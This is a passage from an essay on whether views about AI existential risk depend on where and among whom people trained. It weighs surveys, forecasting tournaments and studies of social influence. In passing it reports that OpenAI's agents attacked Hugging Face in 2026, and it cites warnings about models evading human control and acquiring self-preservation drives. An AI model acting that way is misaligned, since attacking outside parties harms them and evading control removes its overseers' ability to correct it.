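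Someone who wants to resist can start by questioning pre-rationality. The blog post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes it as the idea that you should treat the details of how you came to exist like an update, and calls the paper interesting but "not clearly right". One reason for doubt is that pre-rationality covers every prior you might have received, including mad ones. A woman may sensibly think that if a lunatic had designed her brain, she would have had mad opinions about an unchanged universe. Pre-rationality forbids this, because it requires that her opinions would have been appropriate even then. It seems more natural to say that she would have been wrong. She still needs to consider how likely it is that something similar actually happened to her, but Vavova's principle already requires that.

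Another response is to deny that the two priors arose in the same way. Cohen could do this with evidence that Harvard's teachers were unusually domineering. Plantinga's Christian can do it by saying that the Holy Spirit guided her and not her rivals. Hanson's argument shows that she cannot regard her faith as a better guide than other people's while granting that it arose in the same way. It does not show that her claim about the Holy Spirit is wrong, since pre-priors may differ too.

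Finally, the argument applies only to disagreements that come from different priors. Two astronomers with the same priors can still disagree if one has seen better data or made a mistake in his calculations. Most actual disputes probably come partly from priors and partly from differences in evidence or mistakes in reasoning. In those cases Vavova's principle is more useful, because it doesn't assume that anyone reasons perfectly.

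### Checking as well as doubting

Discovering an irrelevant influence on a belief can also be a reason to investigate. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that philosophers have overlooked this response because they ask only whether to give up the belief. In one of his examples, Jane spends two months with the historical documents in a library and concludes that Catherine the Great used to sing Homer's poems in the bath. She then hears that forgers have replaced documents in one of the city's more than 800 libraries. The chance that it was hers is about one in 800, which is too small to make her give up her conclusion but is a good reason to phone and ask. When she does, she learns that forgers replaced over 90 per cent of the historical documents there before she began her research, so she has to give up her conclusion.

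Because the forgery did not change between the two conversations, Yarandi infers that the right response to an influence depends on how much the believer knows about it. If you learn that a skilled hypnotist gave you a belief, you should drop it. A child who learned how litmus paper works because his father promised him a toy has nothing to worry about. Many cases fall between these. Silvia, a historian of medicine whose father was a prominent communist, finds documents showing that the Soviet authorities contained an outbreak of plague in the late 1930s. A friend who hasn't read them says that her upbringing may have biased her. Yarandi thinks this gives Silvia a reason to check her conclusion but not yet sufficient reason to abandon it. He adds that checking would be to her credit, but that she would not be at fault for leaving the matter alone.

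This fits well with Vavova's account if we think in degrees of confidence. Silvia can become slightly less confident and also go back to the archive. But Yarandi seems wrong to say that someone who has to give up her belief no longer has this kind of reason to investigate. After the phone call, Jane has more reason than before to look for other documents about Catherine.

Yarandi suggests that Silvia could take psychological tests to find out how her upbringing affects her judgment, or look for more evidence about the outbreak. He says enough evidence can make a bias harmless, as with Dan, who grew up disliking his father's belief that the sun goes round the earth and later became an astronomer. Yarandi overlooks the difficulty that a biased person may also overrate his evidence. Dan avoids this problem mainly because astronomers who never met his father agree with him, which is an independent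 reason to trust his judgment.

Silvia can look for the same kind of support by showing her documents to people without her background and seeing whether they reach the same conclusion. Cohen could have asked philosophers who trained at neither Oxford nor Harvard to read Quine and his critics. The PhilPapers surveys found that a clear majority of philosophers agree with him, which is some evidence in his favour. The strength of that evidence depends on how many of them worked through the arguments themselves and how many got the view from teachers who had got it from Oxford.

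## How far views about AI risk cluster by place and network

Cohen based his claim about Oxford and Harvard only on his memory of his contemporaries. Surveys have measured views on AI existential risk, but they don't provide quite the evidence the contingency argument needs. People who call worry about AI a Bay Area and Oxford belief may mean that the organisations and their money are there, that the worried people live there, or that people elsewhere think the risk is small. The argument depends mostly on the last of these. If AI researchers in Seoul are about as worried as those in Berkeley, a Berkeley researcher can't say that she would have believed otherwise had she trained in Seoul.

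### Organisations and funders

The AI risk community is the linked set of organisations, funders, forums and social circles that work on AI existential risk. Its best-known centre in Oxford was the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and which closed in 2024. Berkeley has the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded; the survey group AI Impacts; and METR and Redwood Research, which study dangerous behaviour in AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable systems, are headquartered in San Francisco, as is Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

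People and projects move between these organisations. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction, had previously worked at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer, METR and Redwood investigated at OpenAI's invitation.

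Much of the survey evidence about AI risk comes from one network. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an expert poll run from the Future of Humanity Institute. The survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) adapted that poll's definition of human-level AI, and AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 edition, lists authors in Berkeley, Bonn and Oxford and funding from Open Philanthropy.

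The organisations are concentrated, but their location is weak evidence of who holds the belief. Similarly, most big American film studios are in Los Angeles, but people everywhere like films. The closure of the Oxford institute also may not have changed anyone's mind about AI.

### Where the worried people live

The most useful location data come from surveys of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied many of the people who work on AI risk. In the 2019 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 9 per cent of respondents lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, 7 per cent in London and 5 per cent in New York. Oxford and Cambridge had the most respondents relative to population. A year later, the shares were 6.3 per cent for the Bay Area and 5.6 per cent for London, and answers came from 61 countries. In the *EA Survey 2024*,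 London had the largest share, slightly ahead of the Bay Area.

Roughly one in a thousand of the world's people live in the Bay Area, so even a 6 per cent share is a very high concentration. But in 2019, when that share was larger, more than four in five respondents lived in neither the Bay Area nor London. The movement was also spreading, with the share living outside the five countries where it had the most members rising from 22 per cent in 2018 to 31 per cent in 2020.

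These figures count effective altruists, many of whom care more about global poverty or animals than about AI, and leave out people outside the movement who fear AI. They also don't measure how likely anyone thinks an AI catastrophe is. Testing the contingency argument properly would require asking similar people in Berkeley, Oxford, Toronto and Beijing for their estimates. The AI Impacts surveys are not enough because they compare only broad regions.

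High estimates can also appear far from the hubs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparable was in the 40 to 60 per cent band, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since people chose to attend, and partly to changes in the question and in AI itself. People interested in AI risk probably differ from their neighbours in their views much more than one city differs from another.

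### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts surveys people who publish AI research, most of whom have no connection with the AI risk community. In October 2023, Grace's team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 in any of six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 people (15 per cent) responded. Each respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", two of which had also appeared in the 2022 survey.

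| Probability that this outcome results from | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| future AI advances | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
| future AI advances, within the next 100 years | not asked | 5% (14.4%) |

Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, which includes it. Yet the researchers whose question mentioned loss of control gave a median of 10 per cent, twice as high as the other median. The difference between 5 and 10 per cent therefore means little, but it is still informative that no version of the question produced a median near zero.

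Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the results of the next edition, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. On the general question about future AI advances, the median was 10 per cent, twice the previous figure, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few change their minds. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. Since they answered in late 2024, their views do not reflect events in 2025 or 2026.

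In the 2023 edition, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10 per cent, while those who had studied in North America or Europe gave 5 per cent. This regional difference is not what one would expect from the contingency argument. Researchers in universities and in industry both gave 5 per cent.

The regional difference should not be given much weight. On another question, about the overall long-run effects of human-level AI, respondents educated in Asia and in North America gave the same median probability, 5 per cent, to "extremely bad" outcomes, but those educated in Asia gave more to "extremely good" ones. They also expected human-level AI about eleven years sooner, so they may expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad. The category also groups China with India, Japan and the rest of the continent, and someone who studied in Beijing may now work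 in Berkeley. The comparison does rule out, at least among published AI researchers who answer surveys, a pattern in which Americans and Europeans are worried and everyone else is unconcerned.

How much people have thought about the subject seems to matter a little. Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among those who had thought little about them. (The paper also says that 71 per cent of the first group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 per cent. That figure is best ignored, because it is incompatible with the median of 5 per cent that the paper gives elsewhere for the same group and outcome.) *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also reports that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned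 about catastrophe. Thinking about the risk may make people worry, or people who already worry may think about it more.

Suppose the researcher in Berkeley puts the risk at 30 per cent. These surveys suggest that if she had become an AI researcher somewhere else, she would most likely have given a lower figure, perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. She might hardly have thought about the risk unless someone asked, and she would probably have worked on something else. This difference is real, but it is much smaller than the one between the Catholic twin and the Presbyterian twin, or between accepting and rejecting the analytic/synthetic distinction, because she would still have agreed that the risk is worth taking seriously.

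### Does the survey exaggerate?

All this depends on whether the people who answered resemble the people who didn't. When Katja Grace, who leads the survey, posted the 2023 results as *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a commenter objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. The response rate in 2024 was lower still, at about 10 per cent. About 4 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited that year responded and gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The survey alone can't rule out that everyone who didn't respond would have said zero, though nobody thinks they would have.

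In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives several reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents were paid, which should attract people who don't care about the topic. About 95 per cent of those who answered any questions in 2023 reached the end. Only 10.3 per cent said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, so members of the AI risk community cannot have made up much of the sample, though the respondents who agreed to be named include Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Among respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median was still 5 per cent.

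This last check shows that enthusiasts did not produce the result, but it does not address the commenter's worry that dismissive researchers stayed away. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about one in ten non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions, though she doubts the number is that high. If it is, and all of them would have answered zero while the other non-respondents resemble the people who did answer, the true median in 2023 would have been at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received. According to Grace, the answer at that point was still 5 per cent. A much larger boycott by sceptics would lower the median, but there is no evidence of one. She also found that researchers educated in Asia, who gave higher estimates, were less likely than average to respond, which would have pushed the result down.

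Some critics suspect that AI Impacts slants its survey to please its funders. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that AI Impacts spends much of it on paying respondents, in order to reduce bias. That is a reasonable answer to a charge of cheating, but a funder can also influence results without any dishonesty, by repeatedly paying for the same question to be asked when other questions would give a different impression.

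Another survey, described in Portfolio, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since someone can think there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation. In the 2024 edition, 83 per cent thought that AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Researchers who are asked for a probability of extinction give one that is far from negligible, but very few raise the subject themselves. The AI risk community is unusual in how much attention it gives the risk, perhaps more than in how probable it thinks the risk is.

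The number itself may also be unreliable. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude, depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some unlikely events. The effect on AI researchers is probably smaller, because they are more used to numbers and those who had thought more about AI risk did not give lower answers, but nobody has shown how much smaller.

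### Forecasters and the public

The clearest evidence that able people outside the network rate the risk low comes from a forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants: experts on various threats to humanity, and "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. Williams, writing with the institute, reports 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The organisers put them in teams, had them debate, and offered prizes for accuracy.

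The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 per cent. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the experts' figure as the result for the whole tournament. The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the groups closer together, but in most risk categories it did not, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

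Of the groups here, the superforecasters are most like Cohen's Harvard graduates, because they heard the case for worrying and were not persuaded. But they differ from the experts in occupation and habits of thought as well as in social circles, so the gap cannot be attributed to place. The tournament also asked only about extinction by 2100, while AI Impacts included permanent disempowerment and mostly set no deadline, which should make its estimates higher. The forecasts also predate the release of ChatGPT.

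The institute's current panel of experts is similarly split over how fast AI will progress. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of its forecasts, and the median expert expected much less than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found academics more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. The universities represented included Berkeley and Stanford, so a researcher's employer may matter more than her city. Even so, 20 of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

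The American public expects slow progress in AI but still worries about it. In an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53 per cent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 56 per cent of AI experts. In 2024, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the Existential Risk Observatory found that more than half of Americans were concerned about existential threats from AI.

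These polls show that people outside a few Bay Area and Oxford circles also take the possibility seriously. But respondents gave quick answers rather than considered estimates, and "somewhat likely" could mean almost anything. The polls also covered only Americans, so they don't measure opinion in other countries.

### How independent is concern elsewhere?

Many of the warnings that attracted attention in September 2026 came from inside the network. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.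 According to SMARTmania's Czech report on the series, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of extinction at about a half and Nanda at 10 per cent or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative. These people know a great deal about AI, but it would be a mistake to count each of them as a separate witness, because they also know each other's arguments and several have been colleagues.

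Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal are better evidence because both helped to develop modern neural networks and neither learned the field from the AI risk community. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times, quotes Hinton telling the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", though nobody knows how to estimate it. Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon".

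Hinton's figure is less independent of the AI safety community than he is. Hubinger had given almost the same probability over the same ten years that week, so Hinton was probably endorsing a number that was already in the news. He and Bengio also share a research tradition and have had years to hear the community's arguments. In 2023 both signed the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organisation. Their careers show that someone can come to this belief without having trained in Berkeley or Oxford, but we can't infer how often that happens, because people cite Hinton and Bengio partly because they hold it.

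*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on a broader group of 272 experts from 37 countries. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed. But the study counted a loss of 100 billion dollars as catastrophic, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. The experts also saw one another's reasoning between rounds, as IDM explains, so their final ratings were not independent. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a smaller Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. They responded a month after the September warnings, which may have affected their answers.

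Older answers from ordinary AI researchers are harder to attribute to social influence. The medians in the AI Impacts survey were the same in 2022 and 2023, although ChatGPT, two prominent open letters and heavy press coverage came in between. According to AI Impacts, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was also the same in 2016. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, so some of those researchers may have got the idea indirectly from Oxford. But most of them had little to do with the AI risk community, and they had far less reason then than they would now to think that worrying about extinction was respectable.

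## Selection and social influence in the clustering of AI risk views

Suppose that most of the Berkeley researcher's friends, like her, put AI existential risk at about 30 per cent. They might agree because of selection, where people join or stay in a community because they already hold its view or are disposed to. Or they might agree because of social influence, where people come to hold a view because of those around them. The contingency argument depends on social influence. If she moved to Berkeley because she was already worried, she can't say that she would have believed otherwise in Toronto.

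### Adam's Party

In Roger White's example Adam's Party, Adam invites only people who believe p, so everyone at the party believes it. But no guest believes p because she is there. She would still have believed it if she had gone to a party across the street where nobody else does. A guest who notices that everyone agrees has learned something about how Adam chose his guests, but this gives her no reason to doubt p.

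It shouldn't reassure her either. After an evening among forty people who agree with her, she may well feel surer of p, but Adam would have filled the room with believers whether or not p was true. For the same reason, an outsider who hears that all forty guests believe p learns almost nothing about p. So if selection explains why worried people cluster in Berkeley, a worried person there can set aside this version of the contingency argument, but neither she nor anyone else should give much weight to how many of her colleagues agree with her.

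The number of guests could matter if we also knew how many people Adam had to choose from. Suppose a thousand competent people had considered p and Adam invited everyone who accepted it. Eight hundred guests would then be much better evidence for p than twenty. To reason this way about AI risk, we would have to count the people who read the arguments, found them weak and went back to their own work, but nobody keeps a list of them.

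Selection also doesn't explain why a guest believed p before Adam invited her. Perhaps the researcher became worried at sixteen because a cousin lent her a book. If so, the contingency argument applies again, this time to the cousin's influence rather than Berkeley's. Or perhaps she likes long abstract arguments and would have been worried in any city, but not if she had a different temperament.

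Social influence does not always count against a belief. Like Bogardus's friend of Copernicus, the researcher might have arrived in Berkeley unconcerned and learned of good evidence there, such as experimental results, that she would not have found elsewhere. The influence should trouble her if she would have adopted the local view whatever the experiments showed, but she has little reason for doubt if reassuring results would have left her unconcerned.

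### Why observation rarely separates the two

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) opens with a question parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Shalizi and Thomas give several reasons why two friends, Ian and Joey, might both jump. Joey's example might inspire Ian. They may have become friends because both enjoy jumping off bridges, or because both love roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills leads them to jump. Or both may be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when jumping was safer than staying on the bridge as it collapsed.

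All these explanations predict that the two friends will jump, but they differ on what Ian would have done if someone had held Joey back. The contingency argument depends on that kind of counterfactual.

Knowing who acted first is not enough to show that one friend influenced another. Suppose Joey jumps on Monday and his friend Ian jumps on Tuesday. Joey's jump suggests that he likes thrills and, since friends tend to share tastes, that Ian does too. Ian's taste for thrills makes him more likely to jump on Tuesday, so Joey's jump predicts Ian's even if Ian never hears about it. In the same way, people whose friends worried about AI in 2020 might have been more likely than others to start worrying by 2022 even if none of them ever discussed it.

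Comparing people with similar traits helps only if they are matched on the right traits. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of how an online service spread among users of an instant-messaging system, where researchers matched people on 46 characteristics. The comparison could still mislead if an unrecorded characteristic affected both whom people befriended and whether they adopted the service. With AI risk, the most likely characteristics of this kind are hard to measure, such as a fondness for speculative argument or a general anxiety about the future.

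The opposite mistake is also possible, because when a view spreads between friends, an unrelated trait can look like its cause. If mathematicians mostly befriend other mathematicians, and worry about AI happens to start among a few of them, a later survey will show that mathematicians are unusually worried. Their training may have affected only who befriended whom, but the survey could easily be read as evidence that mathematical training helps people see the danger.

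Friends usually share surroundings as well, a problem that *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding. Friends who work in San Francisco, for example, may see new AI systems months before the public does. If those systems worry them, they agree because they saw the same things, and what they saw might be a good reason to worry.

The economist Charles Manski calls a closely related difficulty the reflection problem. His lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006) compares it to watching a man and his image in a mirror move together. However long you watched, you could not tell whether the image moves the man, the man moves the image or something else moves both, unless you already knew something about optics and human behaviour.

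Suppose that each member of a group moves part of the way from the estimate she would have reached alone towards the group's average. Take a group in Berkeley whose members would have averaged 30 per cent if each had thought about AI alone. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, the high estimates fall and the low ones rise, but the average is still 30 per cent, as it would be if they had no influence on one another.

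An observer who sees only the average can't tell these groups apart, but they differ in what a member would say if she moved away. Suppose she would have said 30 per cent alone, and she joins a large group elsewhere that averages 6 per cent. If nobody influences her, she still says 30. If she moves halfway towards the group, she says 18. Individual estimates would distinguish the two cases only if we also knew what each person would have said alone.

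Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, proves more generally that a researcher who doesn't already know which groups people look to can't work this out from their behaviour alone, or even tell whether social influence exists. In his example, the researcher knows each student's ability, ethnicity and achievement. Depending on what the researcher assumes about the groups, the same data fit either a theory in which students mirror their group's achievement and ability has no direct effect, or one in which the group has no effect. Manski thinks this is why many economists could go on dismissing most social effects while sociologists treated them as fundamental. Beliefs about social influence therefore also varied with where people trained.

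### When somebody else chooses your friends

Random assignment avoids much of this problem because people can't choose companions who resemble them. In August 2013, Sciences Po, a French university whose students are unusually interested in politics, divided its new students by alphabetical order into groups of about 16. The groups spent a week on games and tours of Paris, had no political activities, and broke up before classes began. The following March, Algan, Dalvit and colleagues (2025), in *Friendship Networks and Political Opinions*, asked the students to place themselves on a scale from 1 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right).

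The average gap between two students was 1.93 points. Being in the same group reduced it by 0.16 points, or about 8 per cent, and made two students 17 percentage points more likely to become lasting friends. Alphabetical order is not fully random, since surnames can reflect family background, but Algan and colleagues ran further checks to deal with this. It is striking that a week of games made a difference that lasted for six months, though most of the gap remained.

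Friendship made students' opinions more similar mainly when their politics were already similar before they arrived. These friends tended to join the same political associations, which gave them more chances to talk about politics. Friendship did not lead students who started far apart politically to join the same associations, and it had no significant effect on the gap between their opinions.

Selection and social influence can strengthen each other. A student who is mildly worried about AI might look for friends who share her concern and then become much more worried because of them. Both causes help explain her belief, since she would not have met these friends without her initial worry and would have stayed mildly worried without their influence.

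Strother, Piston and colleagues (2020), in *College roommates have a modest but significant influence*, studied first-year students and their assigned roommates. Strother (2021) reports in *College roommates influence each other's political ideology* that over 1,600 students answered surveys before the year began and at its end, and that only 24 per cent changed their ideological position. Students as a whole did not move to the left, but roommates became more alike. This influence would not have been visible in a comparison of the university's average at the start and end of the year.

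Nobody has run such an experiment on AI risk by randomly choosing who moves to Berkeley. Years in a community that provides someone's job and most of her friends could affect her views far more than a week of games. But most of the students' opinions stayed the same after they spent time with people they had not chosen, so it would be wrong to assume that a few worried friends are enough to make anyone worried.

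### What one member's belief tells an outsider

An outsider who hears that a member of the AI risk community is worried would like to know how much evidence that is. Let s be the share of members who would hold the local view whether or not it was true. Some of them joined only because they already held it, and others absorbed it after joining. The remaining members judge for themselves, and, to take invented figures, they accept the view with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio of one member's belief is then

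(s + 0.8(1 − s)) / (s + 0.2(1 − s)).

The last column of the table gives the confidence of an outsider who started at 50 per cent and then heard what this one member believes.

| s | Chance that she holds the view if it is true | Chance that she holds it if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Outsider's new confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 85% | 40% | 2.13 | 68% |
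| 0.5 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 92% | 1.07 | 52% |

A member's belief quickly becomes weaker evidence as fewer members judge for themselves. Even if half of them do, and judge well, the ratio is only 1.5, because the outsider doesn't know whether he is listening to one of them. Asking ten members doesn't help much, because he could multiply their ratios together only if they had judged independently, and they have probably read the same essays and discussed them with one another.

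A member who rejects the local view is much better evidence than one who accepts it. In this model, only people who judge for themselves can reject the view, and they do so with probability 0.2 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1/4 for every value of s below 1, so the undecided outsider should lower their confidence in the view from 50 to 20 per cent. Real dissenters deserve somewhat less weight, since some people reject a view because they have fallen out with their colleagues or enjoy disagreeing.

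The outsider can't work out s just from how widely the members agree. He should expect nine in ten of them to hold the view if s is 0.5 and the view is true, but also if s is 0.875 and the view is false. He could learn a lot from their agreement if he knew s, but he has to find s some other way.

A member can ask the same question about herself, and may know more about the answer. If she remembers being unconvinced for years and changing her mind after a particular result, she has some reason to think she is not in the share s. But memory is an imperfect guide. Cohen remembered working carefully through Quine's arguments, and still suspected that Oxford had affected how persuasive he found them.

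### Evidence from people who have thought about AI

Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and about 10 per cent replied. He reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the 111 respondents' opinions formed two clusters. In one, people saw future AI as a controllable tool that would have no goals of its own and that we could always turn off. In the other, they saw it as an agent that might develop drives such as self-preservation and escape control.

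People in the first cluster knew less about AI safety research. Field asked about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew the idea at least fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. He also asked about instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name.

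Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But selection would also make sceptics less familiar with the research if people who were already worried read more about AI safety. Many AI safety terms also come from the AI risk community, so knowing them is partly a sign of having spent time with its members or their writings.

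Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated fairly weakly (−0.23) with the opinion that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Much of that correlation could come from the AI safety researchers, who made up about 9 per cent of the respondents, or about ten people. They knew the concepts best and were much less inclined than the others to call the risks overstated. Field recruited most of them through the Cambridge fellowship where he ran the survey.

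He also ran a small experiment on influence. The survey software randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It does suggest that five minutes of reading will not move an expert from one cluster to the other.

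In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

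At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25 per cent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

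Unfamiliarity can't explain why these sceptics were sceptical. They had spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the subject and could summarise the other side's arguments well. They started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, so that the rapid extinction of humanity is unlikely. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. (The groups came much closer on a broader question. Asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30 per cent and the worried participants 40.)

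These results count against the idea that the worried participants held their views only because they had never talked to a good sceptic. They are what we would expect if people's existing dispositions draw them to AI risk. But they also fit the possibility that social influence shaped the participants' views earlier, and that those views had become firm by 2023, much as Cohen's view of the analytic/synthetic distinction was still firm thirty years after he left Oxford. The worried participants came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the effective altruism movement, so many of them had probably spent years in the community.

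Both groups also thought it would be highly informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. The institute suspects this is mostly because they trust their peers to respond to new information, which is reasonable. But if each group takes its cue from its own members, everyone may wait for someone else to change their mind first.

There is better evidence that people new to the subject can be persuaded. The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 was already very worried when it arrived. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk, then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people surveyed before and after the event. Their average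 estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, but the change was much larger among people who had known little about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had known nothing about it.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
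| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This result supports the social influence explanation, at least in the short term. Soares and Kestin ran the study themselves, had no comparison group, and did not ask anyone again a month later. Some people may have given higher figures because they had just listened to a speaker who plainly wanted them to. The survey also cannot separate the effect of his arguments from that of his manner. A useful comparison would be a talk by an equally skilled sceptic to a similar audience. If newcomers moved twelve points towards the view of whichever speaker they heard, their opinions would depend heavily on which event they happened to attend.

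The answers from before the event are better evidence of selection. Attendees who knew little about AI risk gave estimates about as high as those who knew a great deal. The less informed attendees had come to think catastrophe was about as likely as not without hearing much of the case for it, and then chose to come and hear more. This one audience suggests that people can be unusually receptive to the arguments before they hear them and also easily swayed once they do.

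People's own accounts of how they became interested are another possible source of evidence. Rethink Priorities has asked effective altruists how they first heard of the movement, and their answers include friends, books and websites. Their answers show where they met the ideas, but not how much their friends' opinions mattered. The survey also leaves out people who had the same friend or read the same book but were unimpressed and did not join.

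Selection may affect the sceptics as well. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that career choice could push AI researchers' estimates down. Someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone may decide not to build it. If enough people do this, the remaining researchers' agreement that the risk is small is partly like the agreement of Adam's guests, and a worried outsider should not give it too much weight.

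### Selection among arguments

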